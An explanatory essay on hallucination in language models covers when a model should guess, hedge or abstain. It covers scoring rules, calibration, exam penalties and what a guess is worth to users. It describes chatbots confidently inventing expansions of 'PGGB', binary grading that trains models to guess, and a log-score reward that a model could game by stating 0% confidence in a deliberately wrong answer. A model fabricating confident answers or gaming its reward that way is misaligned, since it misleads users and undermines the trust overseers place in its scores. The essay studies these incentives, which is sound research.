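# Should guessing be rewarded? Best guesses, silence and error in language models

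## What a model does when it does not know

A large language model is a program that developers train on a vast amount of text to predict the next word, and then adjust so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Users eventually ask every model a question it doesn't have the answer to, and researchers disagree about whether it should then give its most likely answer, give that answer with a warning, or decline to answer.

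For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly traded in New York, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of them searched the web, and all three made up their answers. PGGB has at least two real meanings. One is the Production Guild of Great Britain, a body for film and television production staff with over 1,050 members, according to EP's *Production Guild of Great Britain (PGGB)*. The other is the PanGenome Graph Builder, software for comparing many genomes at once, which Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024) describe in *Building pangenome graphs*.

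All three chatbots gave a confident guess. ChatGPT first acknowledged that the letters have several meanings, but one of those it listed as most common does not exist. The chatbots could have made the same guess with a hedge, meaning wording or a number that marks an answer as uncertain. Asking for context would have suited this question best, since the right expansion depends on whether the user works in film or in genetics. A model can also abstain, for example by answering "I don't know", or give a vaguer answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. A blind guess at a birthday is right about one time in 365 and a blind guess at its season about one time in four, so the vaguer answer is much more likely to be right but much less useful.

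### Two senses of hallucination

Answers like these three are usually called hallucinations, a word that can mean any factual error or only an error stated with confidence. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the research by Kalai and colleagues, uses both senses. It first describes hallucinations as cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true", but a few paragraphs later it treats the hallucination rate as the error rate.

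Whether a hedged wrong guess counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. If DeepSeek had said that PGGB might stand for Perfect Guard Group Buy, but that this was only a guess, its answer would still be a hallucination in the wider sense, which the model could have avoided only by being right or declining to answer. It would not be a hallucination in the narrower sense. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, defend the narrower sense and call a properly hedged error "a hypothesis offered for consideration". Anyone who adopts their definition judges the answer by whether its wording matched the model's uncertainty, rather than by whether the model should have answered.

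A model that hedged every sentence would have a hallucination rate of zero in the narrower sense but would be no more useful than before. Yona and colleagues therefore require each hedge to match the model's actual uncertainty about that particular answer, which they measure by how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. For example, Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, when asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different dates in three attempts. A hedge would have accurately described the model's uncertainty in that case.

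### Calibration and discrimination

To decide when to stay silent or hedge, a model needs a signal of how likely its answer is to be right. People judge such signals by two properties that are easy to confuse, calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if, over many answers, its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A signal discriminates well if it tends to be higher for each right answer than for each wrong one.

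Yona and colleagues use a toy case to show that a well-calibrated model may still fail to discriminate between its right and wrong answers. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores do not show which forty of a hundred answers are wrong. Abstaining below 50% confidence would prevent none of those errors, while abstaining below 70% would withhold every answer, including the sixty right ones. Hedging is little better, because the user learns to doubt every answer equally.

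A signal can also discriminate well between right and wrong answers while being badly calibrated. One that put 90% on every right answer and 80% on every wrong one would be badly calibrated wherever errors are common, but a cut-off at 85% would remove every error and keep every correct answer. Calibration also doesn't measure how often a model errs. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which is always wrong, and always reports 0% confidence, has no calibration error. Discrimination is therefore the property that matters for deciding when to withhold an answer, and how much of it real models have is an empirical question.

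### Questions that a model cannot check

Some questions are uncheckable only because the model has no search tool. Yona and colleagues give the example of the US television station on which the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debuted. The fact is obscure, but a search might well find it. A search would not help with a private person's birthday that appears in no public record, even though somebody knows it, or with the winner of the 2030 World Cup, which has not been played yet.

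Some questions have no single correct answer. *How many eggs do tigers lay?* has a false premise. *What is the capital of Georgia?* has two good answers, one for the country and one for the US state. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests for when models should decline to answer, sorts its cases into six overlapping groups: unknown answers, false premises, stale information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. Only stale information, which concerns events after the model's training, seems well suited to search.

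A good reply depends on why the model cannot answer, and a bare "I don't know" hides the reason from the user. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether models can tell a defective question, where they should ask for clarification, from a sound question beyond their abilities, where they should use a tool. They gave 18 models over 3,500 questions and let each model answer, say the question was defective, or say it was beyond the model's abilities. The models were much better at recognising defective questions than their own limits. On the knowledge tasks, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score of 72 out of 100 for defective questions and 29 for its own limits. F1 combines how many cases a model catches with how often its label is right.

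Search can even make models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The tiger, World Cup and Georgia examples come from that set. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of correct abstentions on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about two and a half points on average. The harm is therefore modest for most models, but there is no sign that search helps a model recognise a question it should decline. Xie and colleagues attribute the harm to models using irrelevant or misleading search results in their answers.

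Yona and colleagues add that a model with a search tool still has to use its own uncertainty to decide whether to search, and what to rely on when a retrieved page contradicts what it learned in training.

### Why ignorance comes out as fluent error

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation of why a model that lacks an answer produces a plausible false one, rather than gibberish or an admission that it doesn't know. Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur in millions of sentences, so a base model, which has finished only this stage, seldom gets them wrong. Birthdays follow no such pattern, and OpenAI compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to sort them into cats and dogs, but no algorithm, however advanced, can sort them by the pet's birthday.

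To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues imagine a base model doing a second job, judging whether a statement is valid. Half of the statements in this imaginary test are valid ones, drawn as they occur in the training text. The other half are errors drawn at random from all the plausible errors. The model accepts a statement if it assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Let m be the share of statements it misjudges, and |V| the number of valid statements. Then the share of errors in the text that the model itself generates satisfies

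error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration in the probabilities that the model assigns to whole texts, rather than in any confidence it reports to a user. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training text. "Error" here has its wider sense, which covers any plausible output containing a falsehood, hedged or not.

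The factor of two comes from how the test weights statements. A falsehood that the model wrongly accepts has a weight of only 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the test error. Valid statements that the model wrongly rejects enter the test at half their natural weight. A calibrated model must generate low-probability statements about as often as the training text contains them, and because valid statements can make up very little of that output, at most |V|/|E|, the rest must be falsehoods.

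For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". δ should also be small after pretraining, because pretraining trains the model to predict better, and if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

For facts with no pattern at all, Kalai and colleagues replace m with something that one can count. Let s be the share of the N training examples whose question receives an answer exactly once in the training data. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

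error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| now stands for the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The "about" depends on the size of the data. With perfect calibration and a billion examples the formula gives roughly 19%, but with a million it gives only 8%.

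A model could memorise the facts it has seen only once, but they still matter because they help estimate how many facts it has never seen. Alan Turing devised the estimate, in which the share of a sample made up of items that occur once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus occur only once, the corpus has missed a great many more. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) includes a learner that memorises every fact it has seen, even once. On an unseen question it abstains exactly as often as people do in the training text, and otherwise picks an answer at random. This learner is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is almost exactly s. It errs because it copies how often people decline to answer, although the facts they don't know are not the same as the facts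 it doesn't know. For the same reason, adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not by itself solve the problem.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each item from the one before. They trained these models on facts about films and varied how often the facts repeated. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, which the formula allows for. They then deliberately worsened the calibration of small neural language models by repeating a few training examples many times. In one model this cut hallucination by roughly 40%. But when the repetition came late in training, it helped two of the four models and made the other two worse. These experiments support the general direction of the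 theory, though the models were much simpler than a commercial chatbot.

The theorem assumes error-free training data, questions drawn from the same distribution in training and in use, a single way of writing each fact, and answers that are random and independent of one another. Kalai and colleagues expect real conditions to produce more errors. Even a low s does not guarantee few errors. Publications are usually mentioned several times in the training text, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest this may be because neural networks store lists of titles poorly.

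The bound does not constrain a model trained to abstain. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and the theorem allows this because the model's δ is close to 1: it puts all its probability on a reply that is rare in the training text. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a database of questions and answers joined to a calculator, which abstains on everything else. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025), who co-wrote the theorem, says that later training could in principle eliminate hallucination. The theorem therefore explains why models start making fluent errors, but not why finished products still make them.

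### How a grade becomes a behaviour

After pretraining, developers train the base model further, partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a grader scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the model has a one-in-ten chance of getting a question right, a guess scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Over many such questions, training makes the model more likely to guess, whether or not the developers intended it.

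Grades can also shape a model's behaviour without being used in training. Developers compare models on standard tests, and the scores guide their choice of data, training methods and which model to release. If two models have the same knowledge but only one guesses when unsure, that one gets more answers right and scores higher on any test that treats abstention as failure. Kalai and colleagues find that most prominent tests do this. OpenAI concedes that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations"; the claim is that they motivate developers. The evidence for this indirect effect is circumstantial. Kalai and colleagues point to the accuracy figures that dominate leaderboards and developers' own reports, and to an experiment in which a simple method for reducing errors also reduced accuracy, but they cite no release decision that depended on such a score.

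## How a scoring rule decides when a guess pays

Binary grading gives errors and abstentions the same score of 0, so a model loses no points by guessing. The obvious remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. The size of the deduction depends on how sure a model should be before it answers, and can be calculated from that threshold with simple algebra.

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty. If a model's best answer has a chance p of being right, giving that answer earns on average

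p − L(1 − p)

points. Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever this average is above zero, which happens when

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, t. With L = 3, for example, one wrong answer cancels three right ones, so a model must be right more than three times in four to gain points overall.

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Average score of an answer with a 10% chance | With a 60% chance | With an 80% chance |
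|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −8.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A model that is 60% confident in an answer should give it if the penalty for an error is 1 and abstain if the penalty is 3. Whether to guess therefore depends partly on how bad an error is compared with how good a right answer is, and somebody has to decide that before scoring begins.

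The top row of the table shows binary grading. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this rule, whatever the model believes, because at least one plausible answer must have a chance above zero of being correct.

A very small penalty for wrong answers is enough to discourage a blind guess at an open question. Guessing a birthday at random loses points on average once the penalty exceeds 1/364 of a point. Partly informed guesses require a larger penalty. A model that has narrowed the birthday down to two dates gains on average by guessing unless the penalty is at least 1 point.

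### Paying for abstention instead

A grader can also score errors as 0 and give partial credit for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1, an error 0 and an abstention t, then answering scores p on average, so it is better than abstaining when p > t, the same threshold as before. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns this scheme into the earlier one. A right answer still scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t), which equals L. A penalty of 3 points for errors thus gives the same incentive as 75% credit for abstaining.

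In their own experiments, Kalai and colleagues told models the scoring in advance. They used the abstention reward because it is easier to understand. The credit for abstaining is itself the threshold, so it doesn't have to be calculated. A small check with the penalty wording suggested that models performed similarly under both.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a third version, in which a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer loses t and an abstention scores 0. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − t on average. At a threshold of t = 0.85, a right answer gains only 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85.

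All three versions give a model the same incentive to answer or abstain on any one question, but they differ when results are averaged over several thresholds. An error loses nine times as many points at L = 9 as at L = 1, so an average of penalty scores mostly reflects performance under the harshest penalty. The other two versions keep scores on a similar scale at every threshold.

The threshold rule is much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described it for pattern-recognition systems, such as a program that reads handwritten characters and can reject a character rather than classify it. The system should reject a case when the probability of its most likely reading is below a threshold. No other rule gives fewer errors for the same number of rejections.

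Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the reject rate changes with the threshold. Suppose raising the threshold from 70% to 71% makes the system reject another hundred characters. Each had about a 70% chance of being right, so about thirty would have been errors. Adding up such estimates for all the higher thresholds gives the total number of errors among the accepted characters, without anyone having to know the correct reading of any of them.

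All this assumes that the system's probabilities are right. If it assigns an answer an 80% chance of being right when the true chance is 50%, it will accept cases it should reject, and the calculation will undercount its errors. Terven and colleagues likewise warn that their version of the rule gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that the model estimates its chance of being right accurately.

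### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a test of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. In OpenAI's account of the research, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on this test. The older model, o4-mini, almost always answered, while the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of the questions. The table shows their results per hundred questions and the resulting scores at three penalties.

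| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| A model that never answers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher. But it also makes 49 more errors per hundred questions, so its lead disappears once the penalty L for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 (2/49). Anyone who ranks o4-mini higher must think that a right answer does at least 25 times as much good as a wrong one does harm. That may be true for some uses of a language model, such as brainstorming, but it is an odd assumption for a test of factual knowledge.

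Out of every hundred questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than GPT-5-thinking-mini and got two more right. If the two models had learned the same facts, those 51 extra answers would have been guesses with a success rate of about 4%. They are different models, so this is only a rough estimate.

At a penalty of 1, both models score below a model that never answers. Terven and colleagues give an identity that explains why. In their version, a model's average score equals its coverage, the share of questions it answers, multiplied by the amount by which its success rate on those questions exceeds t. A model therefore scores higher than silence only if more than a share t of its answers are right. o4-mini is right in 24 out of 99 answers, or 24%, and GPT-5-thinking-mini in 22 out of 48, or 46%. Both are below the 50% needed at a penalty of 1. o4-mini scores higher than silence only at penalties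 up to about L = 0.32, and GPT-5-thinking-mini up to about 0.85.

Either model might still do better than silence at L = 1 by answering more selectively. Suppose half of GPT-5-thinking-mini's 48 answers had a 75% chance of being right and the other half about 17%, which would produce the observed 22 right answers and 26 wrong ones. If the model gave only the better half, it would get 18 right and 6 wrong, and score 12 instead of −4. Whether it could do this depends on its discrimination. SimpleQA's standard questions also don't mention a penalty, so they gave neither model a reason to hold back its weaker answers.

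### Scoring the confidence as well as the answer

The scoring rule described so far gives no credit for hedging. If the year is wrong, "Probably 1847, but I'm guessing" loses L points, just as a flat assertion would. Kalai and colleagues describe their division of responses into right, wrong and abstained as deliberately simple, and say it would be desirable to adapt evaluations to phrases such as "I would guess".

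One way to give a hedge some weight is to have the model state its confidence as a number and score the number too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, who trained a language model in this way, use the reward

c − (q − c)²

where q is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast was. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q². At 30% confidence, being right earns 0.51 points and being wrong costs 0.09. At full confidence, being right earns 1 and being wrong costs 1.

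If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last form shows that a model loses the square of the gap between its stated confidence, q, and its real chance of being right, p, so it does best by reporting q = p. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by misreporting their confidence. An honest report scores p² on average, which is never negative. So if silence scores 0, a guess with honestly stated confidence does at least as well on average.

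A claim made with full confidence (q = 1) earns 2p − 1, the same as an answer under an error penalty of 1.

| Chance of being right | Honest confidence | Full confidence | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0 |

If we read an unmarked answer as a claim at full confidence, an unmarked guess is worth giving only when it is more likely right than wrong, while a marked guess is worth giving whenever it has any chance of being right. Marking matters most for the guesses least likely to be right. It adds only 0.01 points to a guess with a 90% chance of being right, but at 10% it turns a loss of 0.80 into a tiny gain.

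A guess can earn more than silence even if its stated confidence isn't very accurate. The average reward, 2pq − q², is above zero whenever the stated confidence, q, is less than twice the chance of being right, p. A model with a 30% chance of being right could therefore claim any confidence below 60% and still do better than by saying nothing. A model that claims 90% confidence in every answer has to be right more than 45% of the time to do better than silence.

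The result that a marked guess always beats silence calls for some caution. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns only a hundredth of a point on average, and the time a user spends reading and checking it may well outweigh that gain. The reward also assumes that stating low confidence reduces the harm of an error, since it penalizes a wrong answer stated at 30% confidence only 9% as much as the same answer stated at full confidence. This is reasonable if readers take the stated confidence into account, but if they ignore it, the marked error does them as much harm as an unmarked one.

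The result also depends on using the Brier score. Damani and colleagues prove that, for any given answer, their reward is highest when the model states its honest confidence, and that among answers with honestly stated confidence, the one most likely to be right earns the most. The Brier score alone doesn't guarantee the second property, because a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. Under their reward, doing this earns exactly 0, so it is never better than an honest best guess.

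The trick does work with some other proper scoring rules. The logarithmic score adds the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn 0.5 on average for correctness and lose about 0.69 for its uncertainty, for an average of −0.19. The model would score higher by answering "Napoleon" to every question and stating 0% confidence. This strategy would beat any honest guess with less than about a 65% chance of being right. If the weight of the Brier term were doubled, it would beat honest guesses below 50%. A developer who wants both good answers and honest confidence therefore has to balance the two parts of the reward rather than simply increase the one for honesty.

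Some teachers already grade people this way. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes multiple-choice exams in which students assign a probability to every option instead of marking one. But most examiners who worried about guessing chose a simpler method, taking points off for errors, and have used it for decades.

### The correction for guessing in human exams

When multiple-choice tests became common, critics complained that students could score points by luck. Test designers responded with a formula that they called the correction for guessing, and which specialists now call formula scoring. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains it in a teaching module. If R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and k the number of options per question, the score is

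R − W/(k − 1)

The designers assumed that a student either knows the answer or picks at random. With four options, a student who picks at random gets one right for every three wrong, so taking off a third of a point per error cancels the gain. In Frary's example, a student who knows nothing guesses on all 40 questions of a four-option test. On average this student gets 10 right and 30 wrong, and scores 10 − 30/3 = 0.

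The penalty is L = 1/(k − 1), so the threshold is t = 1/k. This is the chance that a blind guess is right, so blind guessing neither gains nor loses points on average. A guess with a better chance of being right gains points on average. Suppose a student doesn't know the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one wrong option on each. Guessing among the other three yields 5 right and 10 wrong answers on average, for a gain of 1⅔ points. On 24 five-option questions with two wrong options ruled out on each, the average gain is 4 points.

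Examiners were slow to accept this, and for years they commonly told students not to guess if they were unsure. The psychometrician Frederick Davis objected in 1967 that students who ignored the advice were likely to score higher than equally able students who followed it. By the time of Frary's module, almost all instructions encouraged students to guess whenever they could rule out an option.

In *To Guess or Not to Guess*, Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) use a decision-theoretic analysis to show that the formula's penalty never makes a blank the better choice for a student who wants the highest expected score. The chances of the k options add up to 1, so the most likely option has a chance of at least 1/k, the threshold at which answering does as well as leaving a blank.

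However, students who misunderstand the rule or dislike risk do leave blanks, and they usually lose points as a result. Budescu and Bar-Hillel find it very hard to write adequate instructions for them, and recommend simply counting right answers. In a later paper with Yigal Attali, *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*, they present the penalty as an example of highly intelligent professionals adopting a practice worse than an available alternative.

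This objection does not apply to most penalties that researchers propose for language models. An open question has no short list of options, so the best answer a model can find may have only a 5% chance of being right, far below the 50% threshold for L = 1. Even a model that only maximises its score would then do better to abstain. The objection does apply when developers use a four-option test and deduct only a third of a point for a wrong answer, because such a model would still answer every question.

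Formula scoring has also had defenders. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, agreed that the assumption that students either know an answer or guess at random is usually quite implausible, but showed that formula scoring is clearly superior under a different assumption. The usual argument for formula scoring is that it reduces the effect of luck. Ten blind guesses on four-option questions add nothing to a formula score on average, but they typically move it up or down by almost two points. If students leave those questions blank, this random variation disappears and the scores become more reliable. Frary reports that researchers have generally found both the benefits and the drawbacks to be minimal in practice, perhaps because few students are totally ignorant of an answer or because many guess anyway.

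Another of Frary's observations, which bears directly on language models, concerns students who are misinformed rather than ignorant. A student who confidently rules out the correct option and chooses another loses points, while a timid student with the same false belief leaves a blank and loses nothing. A penalty applies to sincere mistakes as well as guesses, and it can't deter a mistake that the test-taker doesn't suspect.

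The other concerns tests on which nobody leaves a blank. Formula scores then rank students in the same order as a plain count of right answers. This holds at any penalty L, because with N questions and no abstentions the score is (1 + L)R − LN, which rises and falls with R alone. Adding a penalty to a leaderboard on which every model answers every question would therefore lower the scores without changing the ranking.

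### Who leaves the blanks

The SAT, an admissions test that many American universities use, used to take off a quarter of a point for each wrong answer to a five-option question. The College Board, which runs the test, dropped the penalty in 2016. By then, economists had begun to ask whether such penalties put women at a disadvantage.

In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2014) gave participants practice questions from SAT history tests and varied whether wrong answers carried a penalty. Every participant answered every question when there was no penalty, but women answered significantly fewer questions than men when there was one. Baldiga found no difference between women and men in knowledge or confidence, and differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored significantly worse.

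Experiments like Baldiga's have low stakes, so Chile's national university admission test is a valuable comparison. *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap* (Coffman and Klinowski, 2020) studies what happened when Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from the whole exam. Under the penalty, women had skipped many more questions than men, and the reform reduced this gap. It also narrowed the gender gap in scores, mainly among high-performing students and in mathematics, social science and chemistry. Because the change applied to the whole country, Coffman and Klinowski could not compare randomly chosen groups as Baldiga did, but they could observe people whose university places depended on the result.

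Rewarding blanks instead of penalising errors doesn't seem to avoid the problem. Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2019), in *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, studied about 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics tests. Wrong answers always scored 0, while blanks scored 0 on half of the questions and earned a point on the other half. Girls left more blanks than boys, and the difference grew when blanks earned a point. Rewarding blanks and penalising errors are mathematically equivalent for someone who maximises their expected score, but people can still differ in how willing they are to gamble under either scheme.

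Other studies found little or no harm. In *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, Funk and Perrone split a microeconomics exam for more than 500 students at a Spanish university into parts with and without penalties, and randomly varied which questions carried them. The penalties did not harm the female students. In *Hit or Miss*, Akyol, Key and Krishna modelled answers to the Turkish university entrance exam and found that women, and able students of both sexes, were significantly more averse to risk, but that this had only a small effect on their scores. They concluded that penalties were worth keeping because penalties make scores considerably more accurate. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* (Saygin and Atwater, 2021), also on Turkey, found that women skipped significantly more questions than men only in the quantitative track. Within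 that track, the gap was larger in mathematics, while in literature men skipped more, a pattern that is hard to explain by a general dislike of risk.

The size of the effect on scores seems to vary between exams. But the studies leave little doubt that people with similar knowledge can differ in how readily they answer when unsure, and a penalty causes their marks to differ as a result. A score under a penalty therefore partly measures willingness to take risks. That is a defect in a history exam, since the examiner wants to know how much history the student has learned.

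With language models it may be part of what the tester wants to measure, but only if the models know the penalty. Otherwise a model that abstains too much or too little for a given penalty may be following a habit from its training. In a 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues in effect tried a small version of the Chilean reform. They ran SimpleQA twice on o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini, which they call GPT-5-mini, first with the plain questions and then with an added instruction that there was no penalty and that the model should make its best guess.

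On the plain questions, GPT-5-mini abstained 63.2% of the time and got 16.0% right, against 20.6% for o4-mini. With the instruction, it abstained only 1.5% of the time and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini had looked less knowledgeable because it was more cautious. The instruction led it to answer about 62 more questions per hundred, of which about six were right and 56 wrong. Those extra guesses would have lost points on average at any penalty above about 0.1 per wrong answer.

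## The case for giving the best guess

The extra answers that GPT-5-mini gave when told to guess would lose points under most penalties. The case for guessing starts from the position of a person who wants to know one of the answers, and who might judge these guesses differently than an examiner would.

The argument has four premises. An uncertain answer carries more information than silence, which carries almost none. A person who can easily check an answer benefits from having one to check. Some decisions must be made before anyone knows the answer. And a model that stays silent whenever it is unsure withholds some correct answers.

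Someone who has no idea when a person was born gives each day of the year about a 0.3% chance of being their birthday. If a model names 12 March, and its guesses of this kind are right one time in ten, the chance of 12 March rises to 10%, about 36 times what it was. An answer of "I don't know" leaves every date as likely as before, and is at most a sign that the fact is obscure.

The gain from a best guess depends on the model knowing more than the asker. *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021), a philosophical paper on how people answer when they aren't certain, gives the example of a coin that everyone knows is 60% biased towards heads. "Heads" is the right guess, but hearing it shouldn't change anyone's mind.

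A guess is also more useful when the guesser is selective. In Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls guessing freely on multiple-choice tests at school, but never writing "John Smith" when a history question asked for a name. Alexander reckons that "John Smith" would have been right about once in 10,000 times and a blank never, but most people won't risk looking foolish for those odds. A person's willingness to guess is therefore a sign that they know something relevant, whereas a model that has learned to answer everything guesses whether or not it does. Alexander uses the example to explain why models guess, not to defend it, and regards such guessing as a failure to align what training rewards with what users want.

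### What a guess is worth to the asker

Suppose that a right answer is worth V to the asker, that acting on a wrong one costs H, and that checking an answer costs c. Silence leaves the asker with nothing gained and nothing lost. If the guess has a chance p of being right, an asker who acts on it without checking gets, on average,

pV − (1 − p)H

which is above zero when p > H/(V + H). This is the correctness threshold from the scoring rules, with the error penalty L equal to H/V. An asker who checks first pays c every time, gains V if the guess is right, and drops it if it is wrong. The average is then

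pV − c

which is above zero when p > c/V.

The second condition does not include H because an asker who reliably catches a wrong answer loses only the effort of checking it, however much harm the answer could have done. Answers that are right one time in ten, like GPT-5-mini's extra ones, are worth having for anyone whose effort in checking is less than a tenth of what a right answer is worth. Checking is also better than acting blindly when the effort is less than the harm it prevents on average, that is, when c < (1 − p)H.

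Two invented cases show how much the thresholds can differ. In the first, a user remembers a scene from a film and half remembers the title. The right title is worth 10 units, starting the wrong film takes away 2, and looking up the plot takes away 0.5. In the second, a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child. The values for a right answer and for checking are the same as before, but a wrong dose takes away 1,000.

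| | Film title | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a right answer, V | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of acting on a wrong one, H | 2 | 1,000 |
| Cost of checking, c | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lowest useful p if the asker acts unchecked | 17% | 99% |
| Lowest useful p with a perfect check | 5% | 5% |
| Lowest useful p if the check misses 1 error in 100 | 5.2% | 52.5% |

Guessing a film title with a 10% chance of being right loses 0.8 units on average if the user starts the film without checking, and gains 0.5 if the user looks it up first. Guessing a dose with a 90% chance of being right loses 91 units on average if the parent gives it without checking.

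With a perfect check, the two cases have the same threshold, which looks wrong, and the bottom row shows one reason why. If a check misses a share m of the wrong answers, the guess helps only when

p > (c + mH)/(V + mH)

A check that misses one error in a hundred is as good as a perfect one for the film, but for the dose the same miss rate raises the threshold from 5% to more than 50%, because the rare error that gets through does so much harm.

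The other reason is that the parent doesn't need the guess, because the leaflet in the box gives the dose. If an asker can find the answer alone with effort s (less than V), silence is worth V − s rather than nothing, and a guess with a reliable check helps only when p > c/s. The obvious way to check the dose is to read the leaflet, which takes as much effort as finding the answer, so no guess short of certainty is of any use. A person trying to identify a film can't look up a title without already having one, and might need 8 units of effort to search by other means. In that case, a guess is worth checking once its chance of being right exceeds about 6%.

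The case for guessing is therefore strongest where the answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. This is often true of the cause of a software fault, because a programmer can try the suggested fix and see whether the fault goes away. In the film case, the user can check the answer against their memory of the scene, but the model can't. Whether the model should guess depends as much on the user's ability to check the answer as on its own.

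### Decisions that cannot wait

Nobody can check a forecast before the event. Dorst and Mandelkern take an example from the 2020 Democratic presidential primary, when the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Joe Biden a 35% chance of winning the most delegates, Bernie Sanders 28%, Elizabeth Warren 18%, Michael Bloomberg 13% and Pete Buttigieg 6%. A forecaster who named only candidates with a chance above 50% would have named nobody. Anyone could truthfully have said "I don't know who will win", so a reader who had to plan around the result would have learned nothing from hearing it.

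The arithmetic changes when the asker has to act either way. Suppose that, without help, the asker would choose correctly with probability q. Following the model's guess instead changes the average result by

(p − q)(V + H)

so the guess helps whenever p > q. The harm of an error makes the decision more important, but it no longer affects the threshold. A guess with a 40% chance of being right would be reckless to act on if errors were costly and the asker could wait. For someone who must pick one of four options now and has no idea which, it is much better than the 25% chance of a blind pick.

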